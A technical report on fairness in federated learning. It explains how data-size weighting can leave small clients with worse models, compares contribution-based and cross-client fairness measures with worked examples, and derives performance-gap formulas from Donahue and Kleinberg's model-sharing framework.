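# Contribution-based fairness and cross-client fairness in federated learning

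## What is federated learning, and why do some clients end up with worse models?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their separate holders. Each holder, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines these changes into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos and messages on a phone are useful for training but too private to upload. Federated learning also suits hospitals and banks, because privacy law often stops them from pooling their records. Every client normally receives the same global model at the end, but it can work very well for one client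 and badly for another.

Four hospitals might want a model that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In *When to Adapt?*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) simulated such a group, using one existing image collection to represent each hospital. The four collections were 3,008 images from Pakistan, 1,600 from the TBX11K research collection, 662 from a hospital in Shenzhen and 138 from Montgomery County in the United States.

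### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends every hospital the current parameters $w_t$. Each hospital then trains on its own images: it runs a small batch through the model, measures the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes over its images, hospital $k$ holds a changed set of parameters. The difference between these and $w_t$ is its update, $\Delta_k$. The hospital sends the update to the server and keeps the images. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the old parameters and starts the next round with the result:

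$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ the number of training examples at client $k$, and $n$ the total. This standard method is called federated averaging. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' full models instead of their updates, which gives the same result because the fractions sum to one. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's aggregation weight. By image count, the weights in the X-ray group are about 0.56 for Pakistan, 0.30 for TBX11K, 0.12 for Shenzhen and 0.03 for Montgomery.

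These weights have a rationale. If $F_k(w)$ is the average error on client $k$'s data, federated averaging tries to minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

which is simply the average error over all the images. Every image counts the same, so the Pakistani hospital counts almost twenty-two times as much as Montgomery. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that an aggregation rule also settles which population the resulting model describes.

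The amount of data a client has can also affect the size of its update. A client that makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ takes $E\,n_k/B$ training steps per round. If all clients use the same settings, those with more data take more steps, so their updates are usually larger as well as more heavily weighted. The standard rule therefore favours clients with more data even without a deliberate decision to reward them.

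### Why one model fits some clients badly

In practice, clients' data follow different distributions, which researchers call heterogeneity. The four hospitals' X-rays differ mainly because of the equipment. Scanners and their settings produce images of different brightness, contrast and noise, while the anatomy stays much the same. If the images were alike, favouring the largest hospital would do little harm, because a model that suited Pakistan would suit Montgomery too.

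Shiranthika and Saeedi compared three models on each hospital's own test images: one that the hospital trained alone, one trained on the pooled images from all the hospitals, and one trained with federated averaging. They scored the models with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true diagnoses and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Hospital | Images | Weight | Trained alone | Pooled images | Federated averaging |
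|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 3,008 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TBX11K | 1,600 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Shenzhen | 662 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Montgomery | 138 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

A kappa of zero is no better than giving every image the same answer, so the global model was useless to the two smallest hospitals. Their test sets are tiny, with 65 images in Shenzhen and 13 in Montgomery, but that doesn't explain a fall from 0.85 to 0, because even in Montgomery a single image shifts kappa by only about 0.15.

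Judging by the column for pooled images, a single model can read all four hospitals' X-rays, so the trouble arose in the averaging. McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was poor if the networks had different starting points but better than either network if they shared one. Federated averaging relies on this by starting all clients from the same $w_t$ each round. But the two networks in that experiment had learned from samples of the same data. When hospitals use different scanners, their models probably diverge within a round, and the weighted average then ends up near the largest hospital's model.

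Shiranthika and Saeedi's further trials support that reading. They altered the images to make the four collections look more alike, without changing the weights. Adjusting the style of each image to match a reference raised Shenzhen from 0 to 0.55 and Montgomery from 0 to 0.84, though it somewhat reduced accuracy for the Pakistani hospital. Other methods helped less, and two left both small hospitals at zero.

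Scanner differences are only one kind of heterogeneity. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) also lists clients that see different mixes of outcomes, clients for whom the same label covers different-looking things (parked cars are snow-covered only in some places), and clients who would give the same input different labels, as when two people finish the same sentence differently. One model can in principle serve every client, even if their inputs look different, as long as the right answer for any given input is the same everywhere. In the last case the right answer differs between clients, so each needs its own version of the model.

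To test how much of the damage comes from the weights, Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (2025) ran the same training with and without them in *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*. Their four clients were public collections of brain recordings from very different patients. The largest, a children's collection called CHB-MIT, held 77 per cent of the examples. Random guessing is right about half the time on this task.

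| Test accuracy (%) | CHB-MIT | Siena (adults) | NCH (sleep studies) | Helsinki (newborns) | All examples together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82.6 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 77.5 |
| Weights by data size | 89.0 | 58.9 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 80.8 |
| Equal weights, 10,000 examples each | 81.5 | 76.6 | 68.7 | 81.7 | 80.0 |

Weighting by size improved the average over all examples, as expected, but made the model worse at three of the four sites. Equal weights alone were not enough to restore performance at the small sites. Each client still made a full pass over its own data every round, and CHB-MIT had nearly fourteen times as much data as Helsinki. Performance recovered substantially only when Baykara and colleagues also made every client train on the same number of examples per pass. Some of that recovery may be due to shorter local training, which gives the clients' models less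 time to drift apart, since Helsinki fell back to 69.8 per cent when each client trained on 40,000 examples.

Differences in dataset size seem harmless, or even useful, when clients' data are otherwise similar. In Shiranthika and Saeedi's skin-lesion task, the largest client had 10,015 images and the smallest had 200, yet federated averaging raised the smallest client's score for overlap between the predicted and true lesion outlines from 0.81 to 0.90. In *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) found that one large site together with several small ones did better than equal-sized sites, particularly when data were scarce.

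### Whether joining pays

Comparing the global model with a client's standalone model, the one it would get by training on its own data alone, shows whether the client has lost anything by joining. A low score in the global model isn't enough to show this, since the client's data may be hard for any model. By this comparison, no hospital in the X-ray federation benefited. Three did worse than they would have alone, and the Pakistani hospital did exactly as well. Helsinki's loss was enormous, because its standalone model reached 96.4 per cent on its own newborns.

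Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, applied the test on a much larger scale. They trained a shared next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users and compared it with a standalone model for each user. Plain averaging left 9.22 per cent of users, 7,377 people, with a worse model than their standalone one. When the server took the median of the updates instead of the mean, a common defence against sabotage, the share rose to 52 per cent. The median discards unusual updates, including those from unusual users, who most need the shared model to account for them.

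Results from medicine are often better, and the largest gains tend to go to the weakest clients. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a simulation with four hospitals, using a variant of federated averaging that keeps local models close to the shared one. The hospital with 242 patients gained 3.8 percentage points over its standalone model, and the one with 98 patients gained 8.4. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) simulated a federation of 25 English blood-donor centres, with a method that gives each centre its own adapted model. Twenty-four centres gained, and the one with the best standalone model lost slightly. Centres with weaker standalone models tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.74), but part of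 this pattern is a statistical effect, because a centre whose standalone score is low by chance will show a large gain regardless of the method.

The standalone yardstick measures a client only on the data it has now. Helsinki's model, though excellent on its own data, scored 46.3 per cent on the sleep-study recordings. A hospital that expects new equipment or different patients may therefore want the shared model even if its own model scores better today.

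### Institutions, devices and free riders

Federated learning has two main types of client. Avent and colleagues describe groups of institutions, typically 2 to 100 organisations that take part in every round, and networks of devices, which can include up to ten billion phones or sensors. A phone will probably join the training of a model only once, and the server cannot address it by an identifier, so its contributions are hard to track over time. A group of hospitals or banks can track its members' contributions. It also has more reason to, because institutions often compete in the same market, as Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Fairness in Federated Learning*. For example, a bank that contributes years of fraud records may be improving the model of a rival that contributed almost nothing.

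A free rider is a client that takes the shared model while contributing little or nothing. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) describes clients that make up an update without training. This can be hard to detect because the server never sees the clients' data. According to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), free riders commonly send back the model they just received, either unchanged or with a little noise added, or submit the difference between the last two global models as their own update. Training usually still converges, but the resulting model is worse. For example, returning an unchanged model amounts to an update of zero, so any weight the server gives it shrinks the step that the honest clients' updates would have made.

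Proposals to reward contribution grew out of this worry. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) objects that most systems give every participant the same model regardless of how much it contributes, and proposes giving better models to those who contribute more. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) adds that self-interested participants may not collect data or send good updates if everyone gets the same reward.

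For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between institutions. The interviewees were familiar with the problem that clients with the least or poorest data often stand to gain the most, but their networks mostly avoided it by admitting members of similar size and binding them with contracts. Only one interviewee had seen anyone estimate contributions in a real deployment, and in that case academic researchers did it on a system separate from the clients' own network.

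*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists several notions of fairness, including contribution fairness, under which a client's reward rises with its contribution, and what this report calls cross-client fairness, under which the model performs about equally well for every client. Rewarding contribution with more influence over the global model, or with a better copy of it, can widen the performance gap that cross-client fairness is meant to close.

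## What do the two kinds of fairness require?

Contribution-based fairness depends on what each client receives relative to what it gave, while cross-client fairness depends only on what the clients receive. Researchers have defined each precisely in several ways. To see how the definitions differ, suppose clients A, B and C train together, with two possible outcomes. In the tiered outcome, clients with more data end up with much higher accuracy, while in the level outcome all three have similar accuracy. Average accuracy is 76 per cent in both, and every client does better than it would by training alone.

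| Client | Training examples | Standalone accuracy (%) | Final accuracy, tiered (%) | Final accuracy, level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 55 | 64 | 77 |
| B | 1,500 | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| C | 3,000 | 75 | 88 | 76 |

### Measures of contribution fairness

The most common measure comes from *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*. It takes a client's standalone accuracy $c_k$ as its contribution and its final accuracy $a_k$ as its reward, and computes Pearson's correlation coefficient between them:

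$$r = \frac{\sum_k (c_k-\bar c)(a_k-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (c_k-\bar c)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. The top of the fraction is large when clients with above-average contributions also get above-average rewards, and the bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the tiered outcome, contributions rise in steps of 10 points and rewards in steps of 12, so $r = 1$. In the level outcome, client A contributed the least but received the most, so the top is negative: $(-10)(1) + (0)(-1) + (10)(0) = -10$. The bottom is 20, which gives $r = -0.5$.

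Rewards can rank participants correctly without getting a perfect score. In an example from *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, three participants contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 rank them correctly but score only 0.91, while rewards of 2, 4 and 20 score 1.

The formula is undefined when all rewards are equal, because it then divides zero by zero. This was a problem for *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, which had to score federated averaging, a baseline that normally gives every participant the same model. The paper made the participants upload and download in turn, so that their models differed slightly. The baseline's fairness score therefore depends on these very small differences.

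Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, use the number of examples $n_i$ as the contribution and low error as the reward. A federation is α-proportional if, for every pair of clients with $n_i \le n_j$,

$$err_i \le \alpha \cdot \frac{n_j}{n_i} \cdot err_j$$

With α = 1, a client with half as much data as another may have at most twice the error. Donahue and Kleinberg use this proportion as their baseline because, in their model of client errors, clients would have errors in this proportion if they all trained alone.

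In the tiered outcome the errors are 36, 24 and 12 per cent, in exact inverse proportion to the amounts of data, so the smallest α that works is 1. The level outcome satisfies the definition with an α of only 0.61, although B and C get nothing for their extra data. The definition only limits how badly the smaller client may do, so equal errors always satisfy it at α = 1. To capture reward, the inequality has to become an equation, with $n_i \cdot err_i = n_j \cdot err_j$ for every pair of clients.

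### Measures of cross-client fairness

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across clients. They mainly measure this by the variance. Many later researchers use its square root, the standard deviation, which is in the same units as accuracy:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2}$$

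The standard deviation of the clients' accuracies is 9.8 points in the tiered outcome and 0.8 in the level one. It can also be low when every client does badly. For example, it is zero if three clients all have 40 per cent accuracy. *CRAFT* (2026) therefore treats a decent average as a precondition and compares the spread only between methods with similar averages.

Another measure is the accuracy of the worst-served client, here 64 per cent against 75 in the level outcome. It does not reflect how well the other clients do. If C's accuracy rose from 76 to 95 per cent in the level outcome and no other client's changed, the standard deviation would increase from 0.8 to 9.0, but the worst client's accuracy would still be 75 per cent.

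Donahue and Kleinberg compare errors instead. Their λ-egalitarian fairness requires

$$\frac{err_i}{err_j} \le \lambda \quad \text{for all clients } i, j,$$

so λ = 1 means equal errors. The smallest λ that works is 3 for the tiered outcome (36 divided by 12) and 1.09 for the level one. Ratios treat small errors severely. Two clients at 97 and 99 per cent accuracy also have an error ratio of 3, though they are only two points apart.

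| Measure | Tiered | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between contribution and reward | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Errors in exact inverse proportion to data | yes | no |
| Smallest α | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst client's accuracy (%) | 64 | 75 |
| Smallest λ | 3.00 | 1.09 |

### Why the strict versions exclude each other

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, express the core of contribution fairness as a condition called strict desirability. Suppose that C's data improve the model at least as much as A's would, whichever other clients' data they are added to, and more in at least one case. Then C must receive a strictly more valuable model than A. Strict cross-client fairness requires A and C to do equally well. If a model's value to a client is its accuracy on that client's data,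 no outcome can satisfy both conditions.

Exact proportionality leads to the same result. If two clients have equal errors, $n_i \cdot err_i = n_j \cdot err_j$ holds only if they have equal amounts of data or both errors are zero. When the amounts differ, exact proportionality fixes the ratio of errors, which would be 3 for A and C and almost 22 for the largest and smallest hospitals in the X-ray federation.

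Both arguments need contributions to differ. When two clients contribute equally, Sim and colleagues require equal rewards, and the two kinds of fairness agree.

The arguments also hold only if the reward is the same quantity that cross-client fairness is meant to equalise. Sim and colleagues measure a model's value by how much its training data reduce uncertainty about the right parameters, partly because clients may never agree on a common test set. By that measure, C could receive a more valuable model than A and still score the same, if C's cases were harder. A federation could also give everyone the same model and reward C with money. Sim and colleagues rule out money because some participants, such as hospitals, mainly want a better model, there may be no obvious source of funds, and participants with valuable data may be unable to pay.

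Maximising the worst client's accuracy doesn't conflict with strict desirability in the same way. It allows C to be more accurate than A, as long as this doesn't lower A's accuracy. The two conflict again if the server deliberately gives A a worse model than A could have had.

### Why looser versions can both hold

Few researchers ask for strict equality. Li and colleagues think it makes no sense to require identical accuracy on every device when the data vary so much, and aim for more uniform accuracy at about the same average. Small differences in accuracy can still reward clients for their contributions. Suppose the three scores in the level outcome were reassigned so that A got 75 per cent, B got 76 and C got 77. The standard deviation, the worst score and λ would stay the same, but the correlation would rise from −0.5 to 1, because Pearson's coefficient doesn't depend on the overall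 size of the differences between rewards.

Sim and colleagues' reward scheme lets its designers set the size of the gap. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) gives the formula as

$$r_i = v_N\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\max_k \phi_k}\right)^{\rho}, \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1,$$

where $v_N$ is the value of the model trained on everyone's data and $\phi_i$ is client $i$'s Shapley value, its average marginal contribution over all the groups it could join. The top contributor always gets the full model. A client with a quarter of the top Shapley value gets 25 per cent of the full value when ρ is 1, 50 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 87 per cent when ρ is 0.1. The order never changes, so strict desirability holds throughout, while the gap can be as small as the designers like. These percentages refer to the value of the model and don't translate directly into accuracy.

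Donahue and Kleinberg's two bounds can also hold together, although they write that egalitarian and proportional fairness "can't be simultaneously achieved". In one of their examples, a client with 6 samples and a client with 20 have errors of 1.57 and 0.49, a ratio of 3.19. This is well below the limit of 5 that their theorem guarantees in this case, and α is 0.96, which is within the proportional limit of 1. If the larger client has 40 samples, the error ratio rises to 6.89 and α to 1.03, so the smaller client's error is more than proportional. Even when both bounds hold, the agreement is weak, because both limit how much worse the smaller client may do and neither requires a reward for the larger one.

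The two aims are much harder to combine if contribution fairness sets a minimum size for the reward. *FedSAC* (2024), which objects that correlation alone may give high contributors too little incentive, adds limits on each client's final accuracy:

$$c_i < a_i < \frac{c_i + a_{\max}}{2}$$

Every client must beat its standalone model, but its improvement must be less than half the gap between that model and the best model any client receives. The best-served client can't meet this upper limit as written, so the limit presumably applies only to the others. The tiered outcome passes. The 75, 76 and 77 arrangement fails because A rises from 55 to 75, above its limit of 66. A would have to finish at least 11 points behind C, even if the federation could easily give it a better model.

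### More influence or a better model

A server can prioritise a contributor by giving it more influence on the shared model or by giving it a better model in return. The server increases a client's influence by raising that client's aggregation weight, and every client can still receive the same final model. With model rewards, the server gives clients models of different quality. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a reward as a customised model whose predictive quality depends on the contribution.

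Sim and colleagues' scheme rewards participants only with models. A trusted central party pools the participants' data and calculates what each has earned. It then adds random noise to the pooled data before training each participant's model, with less noise for those who earned more. Because the data is pooled, this isn't federated learning in the usual sense, but the same idea works in federated learning too.

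Influence is limited because the aggregation weights sum to one, so a larger weight for C leaves less for A and B. But the server can give every client a copy of the best model using almost no extra resources. Giving A a worse copy does nothing to improve C's. It can only give A a reason to contribute more, or protect C's advantage if the two compete.

Giving a client more influence over the global model isn't always much of a reward, since a larger weight barely changes the model if that client's data resemble everyone else's. Rewarding clients with better or worse copies of the model can create a performance gap between them even when they all have similar data, because the server deliberately makes some copies worse.

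Some methods adjust both a participant's influence on the combined update and how much of that update it receives. In *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, the server keeps a reputation score for each participant and uses it both as the aggregation weight and to decide how much of the combined update the participant may download. A participant with half the top reputation receives the changes to half of the model's parameters, starting with the largest changes. If it ends up with a poor model, its final accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether low influence or the smaller download caused this.

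Other researchers describe contribution fairness as a matter of reward but adjust only each client's influence. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) does this through aggregation weights. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (Jiang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) presents FedCE, which also turns estimated contributions into weights and gives every client the same global model. The benchmark in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats the aggregation weight itself as the reward. It scores a method by how well the weights match the accuracy that the federation loses when each client leaves.

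### The same names for different measures

Inconsistent terminology makes results harder to compare. Taik and colleagues had to sort the 121 papers in their review by hand because many didn't use the standard terms. Cross-client fairness also has several names. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025), for example, calls it "performance equitable fairness". Pearson's coefficient makes comparison harder still, because researchers use it for quite different purposes. Mukhtiar and colleagues, for instance, describe its use to check estimated contributions against true Shapley values, which tests the estimates but doesn't measure what clients receive.

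| Source | What it measures | Name |
|---|---|---|
| *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* | Correlation between standalone and final accuracy | Collaborative fairness |
| Jiang and colleagues | Correlation between standalone and final scores | Performance fairness |
| Jiang and colleagues | Match between estimated contributions and the loss when a client leaves | Collaboration fairness |
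| Huang and colleagues | Match between aggregation weights and the loss when a client leaves | Collaboration fairness |
| Huang and colleagues | Standard deviation of accuracy | Performance fairness |
| Donahue and Kleinberg | Largest ratio between clients' errors | Egalitarian fairness |

The label matters most in Jiang and colleagues' results. In one of their tasks, six clients trained a model to outline structures in photographs of the retina. With federated averaging, the clients' scores for overlap with the true outlines ranged from 41 to 91 out of 100, yet their correlation with the standalone scores was 0.89, which looks like good "performance fairness". The client that scored 41 had scored 80 with its standalone model, so joining cut its score almost in half. The correlation stayed high because this client had the lowest score both before and after joining. Jiang and colleagues also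 report a standard deviation of 18.7 points, which shows the gap clearly.

Both kinds of fairness compare clients, whereas group fairness compares a model's results for people of different races, genders or other demographic groups, regardless of which client holds their records. For example, if the clients are hospitals, a model can work equally well for every hospital and still work worse for women than for men in each of them.

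## Why does giving a large contributor more weight widen the gap?

When clients' data differ, a shared model is a compromise between them. Raising one client's aggregation weight moves the shared model towards the one that would suit that client best and away from those that would suit the others. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) derived each client's exact expected error in a very simple learning task, which makes it possible to calculate the size of this effect. Their later work on egalitarian and proportional fairness uses the same theoretical setup.

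### Two clients and one estimate

Each client in the model tries to estimate a single number. Donahue and Kleinberg give the example of towns that want to know their own true rate of coronavirus cases. Daily counts vary by chance around a town's true rate, and the true rate itself varies from town to town. Two quantities describe the situation:

- $\mu$ is the sampling noise, the average variance of a single sample around the client's true value.
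- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true values between clients, so it measures heterogeneity.

A client's error is the expected squared distance between the estimate it uses and its own true value. A client working alone averages its $n$ samples and has an error of $\mu/n$. With $\mu = 10$, a client with 6 samples has a standalone error of 1.67, and one with 20 samples has a standalone error of 0.50.

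Now suppose that a small client with $n_S$ samples and a large one with $n_L$ samples share one estimate. The server multiplies the large client's average by $w$ and the small client's by $1-w$, then adds the two. The result is wrong for two reasons. Both averages contain sampling noise, and this part of the error is the same for both clients because they use the same estimate:

$$\text{noise} = \mu\left(\frac{w^2}{n_L} + \frac{(1-w)^2}{n_S}\right)$$

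The second part comes from the difference between the clients. Even with no noise at all, the shared estimate would lie somewhere between the two true values. If these are a distance $d$ apart, it lies $wd$ from the small client's value and $(1-w)d$ from the large client's. The expected value of $d^2$ is $2\sigma^2$, because the true values are independent draws that each have variance $\sigma^2$. The expected errors are therefore

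$$err_S = \text{noise} + 2\sigma^2 w^2, \qquad err_L = \text{noise} + 2\sigma^2 (1-w)^2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and leaves the performance gap:

$$err_S - err_L = 2\sigma^2\left(w^2 - (1-w)^2\right) = 2\sigma^2(2w - 1)$$

This last line is derived here from Donahue and Kleinberg's error formulas. For weights proportional to data size, they state the difference themselves as $2\sigma^2(n_L-n_S)/N$, where $N$ is the total number of samples. With more than two clients, the gap between any pair is $2\sigma^2$ times the difference between their weights.

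The gap is zero when $w = 1/2$ and grows by $0.4\sigma^2$ for every 0.1 added to $w$ above that. It is also proportional to heterogeneity, so if the clients' true values are all the same ($\sigma^2 = 0$), no choice of weights can create a gap. A bad choice in that case raises both clients' error equally. For example, with 20 and 6 samples, weighting by data size gives both clients an error of 0.38, and equal weights give both 0.54.

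Data amounts affect the gap only through $w$, which the server usually sets based on how much data each client has. If the server held $w$ fixed, extra samples from either client would reduce both errors equally and leave the gap unchanged.

### When the large client collects more data

Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, in which a client with 6 samples has a larger partner. The server weights the clients by data size, and the small client's standalone error is 1.67 throughout.

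| Large client's samples | Weight $w$ | Small client's error | Large client's error | Large client alone | Gap when sharing | Gap when each works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.57 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

The small client's error grows as its partner collects more data, even though the shared estimate becomes less noisy. When the partner goes from 20 samples to 40, the noise falls by 0.17, which helps both clients. But the large client's weight also rises from 0.77 to 0.87, which pulls the estimate further from the small client's true value and adds 0.33 to that client's error. If the partner had only 6 samples, each client's error would be 1.33, which is lower than the small client's error with any partner in the table.

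*Models of Fairness in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2022) describes the same effect using hospitals as an example. Larger hospitals skew the combined model towards themselves, so smaller ones get more of the error that comes from differences between hospitals.

But sharing doesn't always widen the gap. With 20 samples, both clients do better than they would alone, and the gap between them is slightly smaller. With 30, sharing changes nothing for either client. With 40, it widens the gap and leaves both slightly worse off.

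### When the server changes the weight

The server can also change the weight while the data stay fixed, which is closer to what happens when a federation rewards a contributor with more influence. Suppose the large client has 20 samples and the small one has 6.

| Weight on large client | Small client's error | Large client's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
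| 0.76 | 1.54 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 0.77 (by data size) | 1.57 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.04 | 0.44 | 1.60 |
| 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Each alone | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |

Equal weights close the gap completely, but the large client pays for it. Its error is 1.04, more than twice the 0.50 it would have alone. At $w = 0.9$ the large client does well, and the small one has an error of 2.04 against 1.67 alone. Setting each client's error equal to its standalone error gives the exact limits. The small client gains from sharing if

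$$w < \frac{2\mu/n_S}{\mu/n_S + \mu/n_L + 2\sigma^2} = \frac{3.33}{4.17} = 0.80,$$

and the large client gains if

$$1 - w < \frac{2\mu/n_L}{\mu/n_S + \mu/n_L + 2\sigma^2} = \frac{1.00}{4.17} = 0.24.$$

Both clients gain from joining only if $w$ lies between 0.76 and 0.80. If either is free to leave, the server can do very little to improve either kind of fairness by changing the weights. It could reward the large client by raising $w$ from 0.77 to just under 0.80, which would cut that client's error from 0.49 to 0.47 but remove nearly all of the small client's gain from joining. Or it could reduce the gap from 1.08 to 1.04 by lowering $w$ towards 0.76, where the large client no longer has a reason to stay.

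The range is this narrow because the example is close to the point where sharing stops being worthwhile. The two limits leave a range between them only if

$$\frac{\mu}{n_S} + \frac{\mu}{n_L} > 2\sigma^2,$$

meaning that the two standalone errors add up to more than the expected squared distance between the true values. The left side is 2.17 when the large client has 20 samples, 2.00 when it has 30 and 1.92 when it has 40, while the right side is always 2. At 40 samples, no single shared estimate can benefit both. But if heterogeneity were half as large, with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and 20 samples, both clients would gain at any weight from 0.69 up to just below 1. The server could then favour the large client heavily without making the small one worse off than it would be alone.

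More weight helps the large client only up to a point. Its error is lowest at $w = 0.88$, because beyond that it loses more by ignoring the small client's data than it gains from a better fit. At $w = 1$ it uses only its own estimate. The small client's error is lowest at $w = 0.40$. Between 0.40 and 0.88, any change in the weight helps one client and hurts the other, unless the server builds a separate model for each.

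With more clients, some may prefer a smaller federation to either sharing with everyone or working alone. *Model-sharing Games* gives an example in which two clients have 5 samples each and a third has 25, with the same noise and heterogeneity as before. If all three share, the small clients have an error of 1.55 and the large one has 0.41. The small clients would do better as a pair, with an error of 1.50, and the large one would do better alone, with 0.40. The only stable arrangement is for the large client to leave, even though both small clients have lower error when all three share than when each works alone.

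### How many times larger one error can be

Donahue and Kleinberg also prove a limit on the ratio between clients' errors, which is what their egalitarian fairness measures. The limit depends on how the size of the largest client compares with $\mu/\sigma^2$, the ratio of noise to heterogeneity. If the largest client has at most $c$ times $\mu/\sigma^2$ samples, then

$$\frac{err_i}{err_j} \le 2c + 1 \quad \text{for all clients } i, j.$$

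In the example, $\mu/\sigma^2$ is 10, so 20 samples give $c = 2$ and a limit of 5. The limits for 30 and 40 samples are 7 and 9. The actual ratios for 20, 30 and 40 samples are 3.19, 5.00 and 6.89.

The proof looks for the worst case. Donahue and Kleinberg show that the ratio between two clients is highest when nobody else takes part, that it rises as the large client gets more data, and that it falls as the small one does. The extreme is therefore a small client that contributes almost nothing and uses what is practically the large client's own estimate. The large client's error is then close to $\mu/n_L$, and the small client's is that plus $2\sigma^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

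$$\frac{\mu/n_L + 2\sigma^2}{\mu/n_L} = 1 + \frac{2\sigma^2 n_L}{\mu} = 2c + 1.$$

The limit is tight because a small enough client can come arbitrarily close to it, so no lower limit would be correct. Donahue and Kleinberg prove the limit for weights by data size and for a method that tailors a model to each client. When two clients share one estimate, the error formulas above show that the small client's error stays within the limit whatever weight the server chooses. If the server gives the large client all the weight, the small client's error is 2.50 and the large client's is 0.50, which is exactly at the limit.

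The limit is a weak guarantee of equal treatment because it rises with the size of the largest client. If that client had 200 samples, another client's error could be up to 41 times as large as its error. However, the difference between the two errors can never exceed $2\sigma^2$, which is 2 in the example. Squaring the errors also exaggerates the ratio, since a client with five times the squared error typically has an estimate only about 2.2 times as far from its true value. Donahue and Kleinberg suggest that a limit on the difference between errors may suit some situations better, and leave it for future work.

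### When treatment is worse than proportional

When each client works alone, $n \cdot err = \mu$, which is exact proportionality. Sharing can move the small client's error to either side of that proportion. For two clients weighted by data size, the error formulas can be rearranged to show how:

$$n_S \cdot err_S = \mu + \frac{n_L}{N}B, \qquad n_L \cdot err_L = \mu + \frac{n_S}{N}B, \qquad B = \frac{2\sigma^2 n_S n_L}{N} - \mu$$

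The same number $B$ appears in both equations, so either both clients gain or both lose. If $B$ is negative, both have lower errors than they would alone. $B$ has a larger multiplier in the small client's equation, so that client's error falls by a greater percentage, to below the proportional level. If $B$ is positive, both are worse off and the small client's error rises above the proportional level. In the example, $B$ is −0.77 with 20 samples, exactly zero with 30 and 0.43 with 40.

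Donahue and Kleinberg prove a version of this for any number of clients. They call a federation individually rational if no client would do better by training alone. In every individually rational federation that weights clients by data size, a smaller client's error is at most proportional, so $\alpha \le 1$ in their definition. The proof compares how much data the large client needs before the small client's error becomes more than proportional with how much it needs before it would do better alone. With two clients the amounts are equal, 30 samples in the example. With more than two, the large client would do better alone before the small client's error becomes more than proportional.

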